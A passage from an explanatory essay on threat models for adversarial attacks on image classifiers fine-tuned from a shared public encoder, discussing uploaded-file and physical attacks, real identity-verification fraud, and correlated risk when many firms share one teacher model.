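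The objection is weaker for the invented firm because it accepts uploaded files. Removing the upload option would help, but an attacker who controls their own phone may be able to give the app a prepared file instead of the camera's picture. The firm needs to test that possibility too.

Physical attacks can also succeed. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that made face recognition systems miss the wearer or identify them as someone else, and stickers that fooled a road sign classifier. An attacker can prepare an example for a camera by optimising it over many simulated angles and lighting conditions. But these attacks don't test whether someone with access to only the teacher can fool a fine-tuned student through a camera. That risk is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the risk from uploaded files.

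Reports of real fraud suggest that attackers often use simpler methods than small pixel changes. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including people wearing masks and using deepfakes or pictures of others. In a later case, according to US prosecutors, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A threat model that allows only small pixel changes would not cover an attack that uses a wig.

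Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring instead of optimisation. This doesn't show that optimised attacks are rare, because a successful one could have made the detector confident in a wrong answer, and the sample would never have reached the researchers. Likewise, ID.me's total includes only the attempts that ID.me noticed.

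### When many students share a teacher

A threat model usually covers one system, but many systems may be fine-tuned from the same public model. Lei, Yang and Zhang assume that attackers can use a public encoder to make examples that transfer to any downstream model. "Any" is too strong, since the damage in their own experiments varied widely between tasks. Vassilev and colleagues say, more cautiously, that a foundation model's weaknesses can affect many applications and users.

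Sharing a teacher also makes failures more likely to happen together. Suppose 200 firms each have a 1% chance of a successful attack in a given year. If the attacks are independent, the chance that ten or more firms suffer one is less than one in 10,000. If the firms all share a teacher and one attack defeats them all, the chance is one in 100, and all 200 are affected. The average number of affected firms is two per year in both cases.

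Each firm's risk is 1% either way, so a firm has little reason to care about the difference when writing its own threat model. The encoder's publisher, an insurer or a regulator may care much more. The publisher is in a good position to test the encoder once, report how easily an attack can change its features and tell users about new attacks. A widely used encoder may get more scrutiny than an obscure one, so switching to a rare encoder to avoid the shared risk could leave a firm with a weaker model.

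Repairs are also slower than for many kinds of software. If the publisher releases a more robust encoder, existing students still contain the old weights. A firm that installs the new encoder will generally have to retrain the head, because the features have changed, and then rerun its tests.
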